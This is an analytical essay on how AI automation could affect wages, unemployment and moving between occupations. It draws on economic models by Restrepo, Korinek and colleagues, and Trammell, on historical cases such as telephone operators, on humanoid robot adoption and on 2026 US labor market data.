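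Workers could lose a great deal during the transition even if wages end up higher. When compute is the limit, companies automate a task only once the compute costs no more than the worker's pay. In Restrepo's model, total wages then rise throughout the transition, although some workers' pay falls for a while. When algorithms are the limit, companies already have the compute and replace people as soon as the software works. Suppose an engineer earns $100 an hour because no machine can do her job. New software might then do an hour of her work with $30 of compute. If AI has already taken over everything else she knows how to do, her pay immediately drops by 70 percent.

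Until that happens, scarcity can raise pay. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this premium with pay on data-center construction sites, where workers earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 percent more than on other sites. The comparison is plausible, but the construction premium could also disappear if companies stop building data centers.

### How far wages could fall

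In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) start from an economy that already has a lot of capital, so their model is more useful for judging what today's workers could lose. They break work into very small tasks, such as recognizing an expression on a student's face, and rank these by how much compute a machine needs. In the model, machines can do increasingly complex tasks over time, but there are always some they can't do unless the brain's finite computing power limits how complex human work can be. With such a limit, machines eventually can do all of it.

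New occupations don't necessarily help workers in this model. Korinek and Suh note that writing prompts for AI systems, though a new job, consists of old tasks such as reading, evaluating and deciding, so it offers no protection once machines can do those tasks.

The table applies their equations to an economy with a fixed number of machines, which could do ten times as much work as all the people. Tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. The table gives output and wages as multiples of their levels without automation.

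| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold and then fall by 85 percent, even though machines still can't do about 9 percent of the tasks. In the last section's extreme case, people doing the final human tasks earned all the income because machines were free and unlimited. Here machines are limited, and workers crowd into so few tasks that another worker eventually adds no more than another machine. Autor and Kausik find a similar peak in their model, where the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker.

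After the collapse, the wage is the same as it would be without automation, so Restrepo's optimistic result and Korinek and Suh's pessimistic one are compatible. Workers can earn no less than in a world without machines and still earn 85 percent less than they did at the peak. Trammell disputes Korinek and Suh's estimate of where wages would settle. He argues that economic theory alone can't determine that level, because there are many equally reasonable ways to turn a model of today's economy into one where machines replace people perfectly. The 85 percent figure is therefore an illustration of how sharp the fall could be, not a forecast.

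More machines can postpone the fall in wages. When people have 10 percent of the tasks left, workers stay scarce only if machines could do more than nine times as much work as all the people. This rises to 19 times at 5 percent and 39 times at 2.5 percent. To keep workers scarce, the number of machines per worker must roughly double each time the share of tasks left to people halves.

Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. With the numbers they choose, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. If human tasks have no maximum complexity and their share shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year. If it shrinks by 9 percent, wages grow by 18 percent, the fastest possible rate. At 15 percent, wage growth slows to 6 percent, and above 18 percent wages collapse. These thresholds are high because machines in the model produce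 output worth half their own value each year.

Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and find that wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of tasks only humans can do. In that case, wages collapse at first but start to recover around the ninth year, once capital accumulation has caught up with automation. By then, many older workers would have retired or used up their savings.

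A government could slow automation to keep wages growing. In the 20-year scenario, the policy that maximizes wage growth starts to slow automation in year 14. The country loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

In the simulations, wages don't affect the speed of automation, but companies have more reason to automate a task when the people doing it are expensive. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham credits Trammell with this objection and concludes that labor's share could fall even if human work had no maximum complexity.

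### Cheap robots and scarce land

Workers also need equipment, and robots would compete with them for it. Trammell considers an economy where investors can buy either robots or equipment that people and robots both use. If equipment earns a third of income, his equations imply that each worker ends up with equipment worth half the price of a robot that can replace a person.

Cheap robots are worse for wages than expensive ones. Suppose each worker now has $100,000 of equipment. If a robot costs $200,000, wages stay the same. At $25,000, investors build so many robots that equipment per worker falls to $12,500 and wages halve. At $1.6 million, they add equipment until each worker has $800,000 worth, and wages double. Restrepo's zone argument leaves out this effect because compute is the only capital in his model and people in the zone don't need to bid for tools.

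Capital could also move into production that uses no people. With the same one-third share, Trammell's equations for this case imply that wages halve each time machine-only production becomes four times as productive, unless technology also makes people more productive. More compute may not make up for a lack of physical equipment. In the model in *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, adding AI after full automation raises wages, but the gains level off if intelligence and physical production are complements.

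If AI speeds up research, wages could rise again after a collapse. In Restrepo's version with AI scientists, if compute grows by 20 percent a year and technology improves by 5 percent, output grows by 25 percent and production workers' wages by 5 percent, though labor's share of income still tends to zero. This wage growth requires new technology to improve people's work as much as machines' work, which is doubtful if most research is about better machines.

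Land, minerals and energy create a more lasting problem because investors can't produce unlimited amounts of them. Korinek and Suh model a fixed natural resource that receives 10 percent of income. Once machines and people are interchangeable, increasing the total work they do leaves each worker with less of the resource, so wages fall. A tenfold increase lowers wages by about 21 percent, and a thousandfold increase halves them. If the resource received 30 percent of income, the thousandfold increase would lower wages by 87 percent.

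In the simulation with the 10 percent share, even slow automation hurts workers. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25, even though there are always tasks that machines can't do. The shortage of resources limits the capital growth that would otherwise keep workers scarce.

Higher prices for land and energy would also reduce what workers can buy. Suppose a household spends half its income on housing, heating and food. If demand from AI companies doubles those prices while automation halves the price of everything else, the same purchases would cost the household 25 percent more. With unchanged pay, it could afford only 80 percent of them.

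It is unclear how soon this would matter. Trammell thinks the effect is weak near the economy's current size, because natural resources receive a small share of income. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if both are right, a problem could still arise after machine output has grown a thousandfold.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

Optimists about wages often appeal to comparative advantage, an idea associated with the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. Two people can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in the work that means giving up the least other output.

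Suppose a computer chip rents for $3 an hour and can run an AI system that reviews 100 contracts or drafts 10 legal briefs in that time. A lawyer can review two contracts or draft one brief in an hour. Drafting a brief means forgoing 10 reviews for the AI system but only two for the lawyer, so her comparative advantage is in briefs. Suppose also that AI is plentiful enough for its costs to set prices, so a review sells for 3 cents and a brief for 30 cents. The lawyer then earns 30 cents an hour drafting briefs, which is five times what she would earn from reviews but too little to live on.

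Contrary to a common misunderstanding, Restrepo explains, comparative advantage doesn't mean that AI will leave a whole line of work to people. When a large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and determine their relative prices, as the AI system does with reviews and briefs. *Why I'm worried about job loss* says the theory implies that some human labor keeps some value, but implies "nothing about the wages, number of jobs, or the distribution of gains".

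Trade can't leave the lawyer worse off than she would be working only for herself with the same resources. If she owned good farmland, she could grow food instead of drafting briefs for 30 cents an hour. But if she rents her home and owns no land, working only for herself may be worse than earning 30 cents an hour.

### The rental price of AI chips

The lawyer would earn much more if chips were more valuable in other uses. If the same chip rented for $300 an hour, drafting a brief with AI would cost $30, and she could earn $30 an hour. Chip rents are therefore useful evidence about the limit on wages.

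Patel said in his discussion with Imas and Trammell that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are much better and the world has far more compute. He gave no price data, but attributed the increase to better models, which make each hour on the chip more valuable.

Higher chip rents make it more expensive to replace people only if the AI needs as much chip time as before. Suppose the rent rises from $2 to $3 an hour, but a new model can do a lawyer's day of work in one hour of chip time instead of ten. The cost of replacing the lawyer for a day then falls from $20 to $3. The cost of having AI complete a task as well as a person would is therefore a better guide to wages than the rent on a chip.

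High rents may also be temporary. Korinek and Suh consider a case where software suddenly becomes able to do many tasks but there are too few chips to run it. At first, compute earns very high returns, and adding chips lowers wages because the chips replace people in those tasks. Once all the workers have moved to other tasks, adding more chips raises wages, and the return on compute falls until it matches the return on other capital.

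That adjustment could take a long time. Thompson and colleagues report that annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. They cite a study of computer-vision tasks which estimates that people would remain cheaper for employers for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The study concerns systems that interpret images, so it is weak evidence about agents that can do many kinds of office work. But it does show that machines can become able to do a task many years before people lose jobs to them.

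### Fitting people into machine processes

A worker may fail to find a job even if she would save an employer compute. Patel expects companies to organize production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people can't read. Employing a person in such a process has a cost, which reduces what a company can offer:

highest wage = value of compute saved − cost of fitting the person in

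Suppose an hour of someone's work saves a company $30 of compute. If the company spends $10 translating its AI systems' records for her and loses $15 because machines wait for her answers, it would pay her at most $5. Higher chip rents would also raise the loss from waiting if the waiting machines used the same chips. If she saves 10 hours of chip time but delays 12 hours of other work on those chips, the company loses money at any rent, even if she works for nothing.

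Mistakes can have the same effect. Gans and Goldfarb argue that a company may keep a person on a task because a machine would lower the quality of the whole product. Trammell applies this argument in reverse, to a person who makes more mistakes than the machines. If a process has ten steps and machines do each one correctly 99.9 percent of the time, it succeeds 99 percent of the time. If a person does one step correctly 95 percent of the time, the success rate falls to 94 percent. When each failure costs $1,000, she has to save about $49 of compute per run just to cover her extra mistakes.

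Companies could avoid some of these costs by giving machines other work while they wait or by letting people work separately. Human slowness is also less of a problem in a restaurant or a kindergarten, where the customers are people too. For now, AI is often less reliable than people, and companies pay people to check its work. If companies began removing human checks because the checks caused more errors and delays than they prevented, that would be an early sign of the change Patel expects.

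## How fast displaced workers can change occupation

Many office workers could lose their jobs to AI long before machines can do everything, while building firms and care homes are still short of staff. How much unemployment this causes depends on how quickly people can move from one kind of work to the other. Korinek and colleagues estimate this effect in their September 2026 model. Their institute belongs to Anthropic, which sells the technology they study, but they publish their equations, so anyone can check how much each assumption matters.

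In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of American workers. The other 38 percent do mostly manual or personal work, and a growing economy needs more of it. Anthropic's web page about the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, uses construction as an example. If AI speeds up designs and permits, builders can start more projects and will need more workers.

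### The model's inputs

Korinek and colleagues describe AI with five numbers: the share of tasks it affects, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity when they do, how often it replaces the worker rather than helping, and how many new human tasks appear for each one it automates.

Two more numbers describe how hard it is to change occupation. The search discount is the weight the model gives to job seekers from the other group of occupations, relative to those who already have the right background. The posting speed describes employers in growing occupations, and is the share of the workers they still need that they advertise for each month.

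| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Search discount | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
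| Posting speed, per month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimate that, in mid-2026, AI affected 14 percent of tasks and people used it 10 percent of the times they did those tasks, which comes to 1.4 percent of all work. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), their coauthor Peter McCrory stressed that none of the three is predetermined.

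In the substantial scenario, the productivity of labor and capital combined rises by roughly

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.03, or 3 percent

The 0.6 is labor's share of income, since AI takes on only tasks that people do. The next two numbers are the share of those tasks that AI affects and the share of instances done with AI. The 0.45 is the productivity gain as a natural logarithm, which means each instance costs about 36 percent less. GDP rises by more than 3 percent because higher returns attract investment, which makes the capital stock 14 percent larger than it would be without AI.

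The search discount is based on data from ordinary times, when about 22 percent of unemployed Americans find a job each month and one in seven of those hired switches between the two groups of occupations. To match these rates, the model counts an accountant looking for construction work as 0.17 of an experienced construction worker, so about six such accountants equal one experienced worker. In the extreme scenario, it takes 25 accountants to equal one experienced worker.

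Korinek and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that switching occupations will be harder than in the past. Only 10 percent of managers and professionals who lose their jobs and find new ones leave cognitive work, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers. Switching is also likely to be harder when many people try it at once. Both reasons are sensible, but AI hasn't yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure the effect, so the figure of 0.04 is a guess.

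Pay also adjusts slowly. In all three scenarios, the gap between what cognitive workers earn and the lower pay at which firms would employ all of them halves each year. Meanwhile, firms lay off the workers they don't want at current pay.

### Three possible economies in 2030

| Outcome at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
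| Labor share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, unemployment would be 2.9 percent among cognitive workers and 3.8 percent overall. Unemployment in the substantial scenario would be uncomfortable for office workers but well within the range Americans have coped with before. In the extreme scenario, overall unemployment would exceed the peak annual rate after the 2008 financial crisis, which was just under 10 percent.

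The substantial and extreme scenarios differ mostly in speed. In the substantial scenario, the model's equations imply that about 0.8 percent of the workforce would need to leave cognitive jobs each year, slightly more than the share that left farming each year between 1900 and 1930. In the extreme scenario, the share is about 4 percent a year, six times the farm rate. By 2030, growth in other occupations offsets about two-thirds of the lost cognitive jobs in the substantial scenario, but little more than a third in the extreme one.

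Wages in the other occupations, such as electrical work and building, rise by a third in the extreme scenario largely because so few people move into them. If workers could switch instantly and at no cost, the equations imply that everyone would earn about 7 percent more than without AI, and GDP would be about 44 percent higher instead of 32 percent.

The unemployment figures also depend on how quickly pay falls, so a low unemployment rate would not prove that AI had left cognitive workers unharmed. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 percent, but they would earn 42 percent less than without AI, and hardly any of them would have changed occupation. If only a tenth of the pay gap closed each year, cognitive wages would be 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

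### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The typical respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. Respondents thought someone who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find one in a new occupation, compared with three months for an ordinary job search. When run on these answers, the model gives GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario.

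About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half. According to Anthropic, around 10 percent held views in line with the extreme scenario.

People also expected AI to be much better at the listed tasks than at their own work. The typical cognitive worker's answers about the list implied that AI would be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, but the same group put the figure for their own working hours at 27 percent. At the lower figure, AI would affect about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario. People may know their own jobs best, or they may find it hard to imagine a machine doing them. Either way, the survey only weakly supports any one scenario.

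### What it costs to start again

The model leaves out several things that could make the transition harder, including rapid progress in robotics, weak consumer demand, politics and the loss of skills that are useful only in a worker's old occupation. In the model, a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns the same as everyone else there, so an accountant who became a plumber's assistant would be paid like an average plumber.

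Workers lost more than that in past layoffs. Korinek and colleagues cite research, going back to a 1993 study by the economists Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, which found that displaced workers earn 10 to 20 percent less in their new jobs than they did before. The losses are concentrated among those who change occupation. If the same losses applied in the substantial scenario, people who switched would earn 5 to 15 percent less than they would have without AI, even though wages in their new occupations had risen by 5.9 percent. In the extreme scenario they would still earn more than they would have without AI, but only if employers paid newcomers almost a third more than they would have without AI, while millions of people competed for the same jobs.

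The automation of telephone exchanges shows what happens to people who lose an occupation rather than just an employer. In 1920, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women. By 1940, AT&T had installed mechanical switches in more than half of its network, usually converting a whole town at once. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares towns that switched at different times with towns that hadn't switched by 1940.

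After a town switched to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. This eliminated about 2 percent of all jobs held by young women there. But young women who entered the labor market later were as likely to have a job as those who entered before the switch. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed secretaries before, and others went into lower-paid work such as food service.

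The operators themselves did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them from one census to the next, even if they had married and changed their names. In towns that kept manual exchanges, operators were about 25 percentage points more likely than similar women to be working as operators ten years later. Automation reduced this gap by about 9 points, and by 14 points for women aged 26 or over. Other jobs in the telephone industry made up only about 1 point of the loss. Operators in automated towns were also less likely to be working at all, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

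A 1933 government report described 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had found work elsewhere, and about a third had done neither. Many were unemployed for a while and then accepted lower pay.

The local economy recovered mainly because young women chose different jobs, and much less because operators retrained. Adjustment to AI could follow the same pattern if students avoid shrinking occupations and older workers retire. The model leaves this out because everyone who changes occupation in it has to become unemployed first, which is a reason to think it overstates unemployment when change is gradual.

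The operators' case differs from AI in three ways that make it less reassuring. The switches eliminated 2 percent of young women's jobs in a town, whereas the extreme scenario eliminates about 13 percent of all jobs. Many of the later generation found clerical work, which AI now does. The switches also spread slowly. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross find that AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching, partly because the operators' work was tied to almost every other part of the business. Companies may find it just as hard to reorganize around AI, but they can install software far more quickly than AT&T could rebuild its exchanges.

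### Which jobs people could move into

The consultancy McKinsey expects a transition closer to the substantial scenario. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers, or 7 percent of employees, may have to change occupation over the next decade. Their range is 6 to 16 million. The central estimate amounts to 0.7 percent of employees a year, almost the same rate at which people left farming in the early twentieth century.

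In the base case, automation reduces demand for labor by the equivalent of 36 million jobs, while growth elsewhere adds more than 40 million. It is hard to tell from these totals whether the people who lose jobs could do the new ones. Only about one in seven of the workers who have to change occupation could do so with little or no retraining and no loss of income. Almost half face large gaps in skills, lower pay or the need for a new credential, and about 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential. Employers could drop some of these requirements, but changing the legal ones usually takes new laws or regulations.

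The two studies also differ on where the jobs will be. Ramírez and colleagues expect management and health care to grow, and transportation and logistics to shrink. Korinek and colleagues put managers and health professionals in the group that loses jobs and transportation workers in the group that gains them. Anthropic suggests on its web page that programmers could become nurses, but registered nurses are also cognitive workers in the model, so a programmer who became one would not count as having left cognitive work.

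Forecasts differ on what displaced workers would need to train for. In the McKinsey study, more than 70 percent of the shrinking employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, and about 60 percent of the growing employment is in the better-paid two-fifths, so a shop assistant would have to move into a more skilled occupation. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, a lawyer might have to retrain for manual work. Some of the economists who reviewed their model doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

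### How long robots will leave those jobs alone

Office workers can move into manual occupations only as long as robots don't take over those occupations too. Sales of humanoid robots are growing quickly. Counterpoint Research estimates that companies shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to the robotics news site HumanoidMegaHub. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth, but *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) also reports rising industrial demand in the first half of the year.

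Most of these humanoid robots are not replacing workers yet. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand are doing real work. Agility Robotics, which listed on the American stock market in November 2026, reported revenue of $174,362 for the first half of the year and had three robots at its main customer's site. A single related company has ordered 1,000 of its robots for $300 million, or $300,000 each, with deliveries due in 2027.

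Robots have improved at unfamiliar tasks, but not enough to work unsupervised. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes tests in which robots made by the Californian company Figure tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never been in. Figure reports that they finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials. A version trained without Figure's data on human behavior finished only 9 percent, so this data made a large difference.

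A rough calculation suggests that humanoid robots won't take over many manual jobs before 2030. About 60 million Americans work outside cognitive occupations. If worldwide shipments reach 55,000 in 2026 and then triple every year, companies will have shipped about 2.2 million robots by the end of 2029. Even if all of them went to the United States and each did one person's job, they would replace fewer than 4 percent of these workers.

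But if shipments kept tripling for another three years, the total would reach 60 million by the end of 2032. Few industries have grown so fast for so long, so this is an illustration and not a forecast. At that pace, retraining could become risky, because someone who started a four-year apprenticeship in 2028 would finish just as robots became common. The total excludes driverless vehicles and single-purpose machines, which could affect drivers and warehouse workers sooner.

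### Could lost wages shrink the whole economy?

The occupations that displaced workers move into also need customers, and people who lose their income buy less. In February 2026, the analysis firm Citrini Research published a widely read scenario, written by James van Geelen and Alap Shah, in which white-collar workers lose their jobs while the owners of computing capacity become much richer (Brady, 2026). Workers cut their spending, companies respond by automating more jobs to save money, and spending falls again. According to The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026), the scenario results in 10.2 percent unemployment, a 38 percent fall in the stock market and a mortgage crisis by 2028.

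Unemployment is even higher in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, yet GDP is a third larger than without AI. The scenarios differ so much because Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy always sells what it can produce, so layoffs in their model can't reduce spending and cause more layoffs.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas works out what an economic collapse would require by imagining an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items even though its machines could produce 10,000.

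In the simplest version of his model there is no investment, and companies produce only what consumers buy:

output = spending that doesn't depend on income ÷ (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)

Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. With a labor share of 60 percent, people spend an average of 62 cents of each extra dollar. If they also spend a fixed $38 regardless of income, output is $38 ÷ 0.38, or $100. If the labor share falls to 5 percent, they spend an average of 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Even if lower prices raise fixed spending to $40, output falls to $40 ÷ 0.765, or about $52.

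If the labor share fell less, to the 45 percent in the extreme scenario, output in this simple model would still fall to $78 unless fixed spending rose. Fixed spending would have to rise by about 28 percent to keep output at $100.

Investment normally prevents this, because owners' savings can pay for new factories and data centers. In a version of the model with investment, Imas calculates that investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to make up for a labor share of 5 percent. If interest rates couldn't fall far enough to encourage that much investment, output would drop to about $37.

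Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy. For that to happen, the labor share would have to fall very far, rich people would have to run out of things to buy, investors would have to see no use for their money, and governments would have to do nothing in response. Imas later added that demand for human services could keep growing after people have all the machine-made goods they want. In discussion with Patel, he accepted that rapid automation could cause a lot of unemployment but thought it very hard for abundance to cause negative growth. Patel found it absurd to think that nobody would want to build more data centers in a world with such powerful AI.

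Citadel Securities, a trading firm, also rejected the Citrini scenario. According to Fortune (2026), its strategist Frank Flight argued that the scenario was wrong about both macroeconomics and how quickly companies adopt new technology.

Imas's argument is convincing about a permanent collapse but less so about a slump of a few years. Investment would have to rise at the right time and by an enormous amount. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Since capital is normally worth about three and a half years of GDP, investors would have to add roughly $66 trillion between mid-2026 and 2030, or nearly two years of American GDP. That would more than replace the spending lost from laid-off workers, but it is hard to believe anyone could build so much so quickly, even with money from abroad.

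A temporary slump would make it harder to change occupation. An office worker who retrains as an electrician, for example, needs customers who can afford to have their houses rewired. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women's employment recovered less well from the loss of telephone operator jobs in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

Compensating the people who lose could also take most of the economy's gain from AI. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to what it would have been without AI, and the gain in GDP is almost three times as large. But Korinek and colleagues also tested a worse combination. In it, AI is only as capable and widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, makes it just as hard to switch occupation, and creates no new human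 tasks, while capital is scarce. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, and restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the gain.

Patel raised this possibility with Trammell, who called it a narrow window. Trammell expects that AI able to replace so many people would also make the economy grow very fast, unless it were only slightly cheaper than those workers. He may be right about the long run, but AI could be only slightly cheaper for several years if chips and electricity remain scarce.

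## What labor markets show so far

If employers had already replaced large numbers of office workers with AI, official statistics would show it, and the pattern would depend on whether those workers had found other jobs. The table lists the patterns to expect if they had, if they had not, and if too few firms use AI heavily for any effect to appear.

| | Displaced workers find other work | Displaced workers don't find other work | Few firms use AI heavily |
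|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive jobs | Fall | Fall | Stay near trend |
| Other jobs | Grow faster than before | Don't make up for the loss | Stay near trend |
| Pay in other jobs, relative to cognitive jobs | Rises | Rises more | Stays near trend |
| Time out of work | Short | Long, or people stop looking | Little change |
| Labor share of income | May fall | Falls | Stays near trend |

Relative pay is a poor guide to whether workers are changing occupations, because it can change most when hardly anyone can switch, as in the extreme scenario for 2030. If electricians' pay pulled ahead of accountants', that would suggest AI had reduced demand for accountants, but not that accountants had become electricians. A falling labor share is also ambiguous, since automation can lower it even if everyone finds a new job. Unemployment, labor force participation and job growth outside cognitive work are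 better guides to whether displaced workers are finding other jobs.

### Low unemployment and weak hiring

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, it fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with a large loss of office jobs that left people unable to find other work.

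But unemployment fell because the labor force (people who have a job or are looking for one) shrank by about a million over the year, while the number of people in work fell by only about 120,000, according to the bureau's household survey. The share of adults in the labor force fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent. An aging population lowers this share anyway. Displaced workers giving up looking would lower it too, but it has barely changed since January, even though firms kept adopting AI, and only 328,000 people had stopped looking because they thought there were no jobs for them. Even the drop in employment is uncertain, because the bureau's separate survey of employers found about 800,000 more jobs over the year to October.

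Those 800,000 jobs amount to only 67,000 a month, and in November employment fell by 6,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Goldman Sachs expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). In May, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Goldman had found a smaller mismatch between workers and available jobs than before the pandemic. If office workers had been losing their jobs while hospitals and builders couldn't fill openings, the mismatch should have grown.

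Economists have also compared occupations or industries that use AI a lot with those that don't. An analysis published on October 14, 2026 by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations hadn't clearly followed AI's arrival either.

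*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman now finds a statistically significant relationship between industries' AI use and both weaker job growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. In the bank's October note, the link with job growth was still too weak to distinguish from chance, as Zhao (2026) reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A result that becomes significant between two updates could easily disappear in the next. The estimated effect is also small. Goldman's June model estimate of AI's net drag was about 11,000 jobs a month, which adds up to less than 0.1 percent of American employment over a year.

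Shallow use of AI would explain why its effects are so hard to find. A quarter of American workplaces use it, but the Census Bureau's question covers any business function, so a firm counts even if it only uses AI to draft a newsletter. Korinek and colleagues estimated that people used AI for 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. If AI had fully taken over that work, the loss would equal about 2.3 million jobs. The actual loss must be much smaller, since people still do part of the work. It would also have built up over several years, while unemployment can change by 900,000 people in a single year.

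### Office jobs that never opened

A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone if it stops replacing people who leave. The Burning Glass Institute, a research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, looked for jobs lost this way. They found that there are 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019 (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

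White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This looks like reallocation, but it began too early for AI to have started it. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and hardly any firm had reorganized its work around AI. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom more likely started the decline, and the researchers accept that both may still contribute to it.

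Their evidence on job advertisements points more specifically to AI. In the year to June 2026, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed across the broader economy.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence also concerns early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do.

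Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in the data for July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment at these firms rose by 6 percent.

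Firms are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, without a corresponding change in base pay. Young people aren't leaving or losing these jobs more often than before. Departures have slowed across all jobs since 2022, and by at least as much in highly exposed work as elsewhere.

These figures allow a rough check on reallocation. The two most exposed groups held 57 percent of this age group's jobs in 2022, so an 11 percent decline there removed about 6 percent of all its jobs. Growth in the other occupations added about 4 percent, or roughly two jobs for every three lost. But the records only count jobs at particular firms, so they don't show what happened to graduates whom none of these firms hired.

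Interest rates don't explain the gap well. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, young workers' job growth differed by 17.9 percentage points. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the difference at 17.8 points, while controlling for its share of college graduates cut it to 9.1. Controlling for interest rates, college share and remote work together gave a difference of 8.0 points, which was too imprecise to rule out chance.

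Education is therefore the most serious rival explanation. If employers had cut back on new graduates for some other reason, the data would look much the same. But AI may be good at the formal, written knowledge that graduates bring. If so, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is hard to explain by a slump in demand for graduates.

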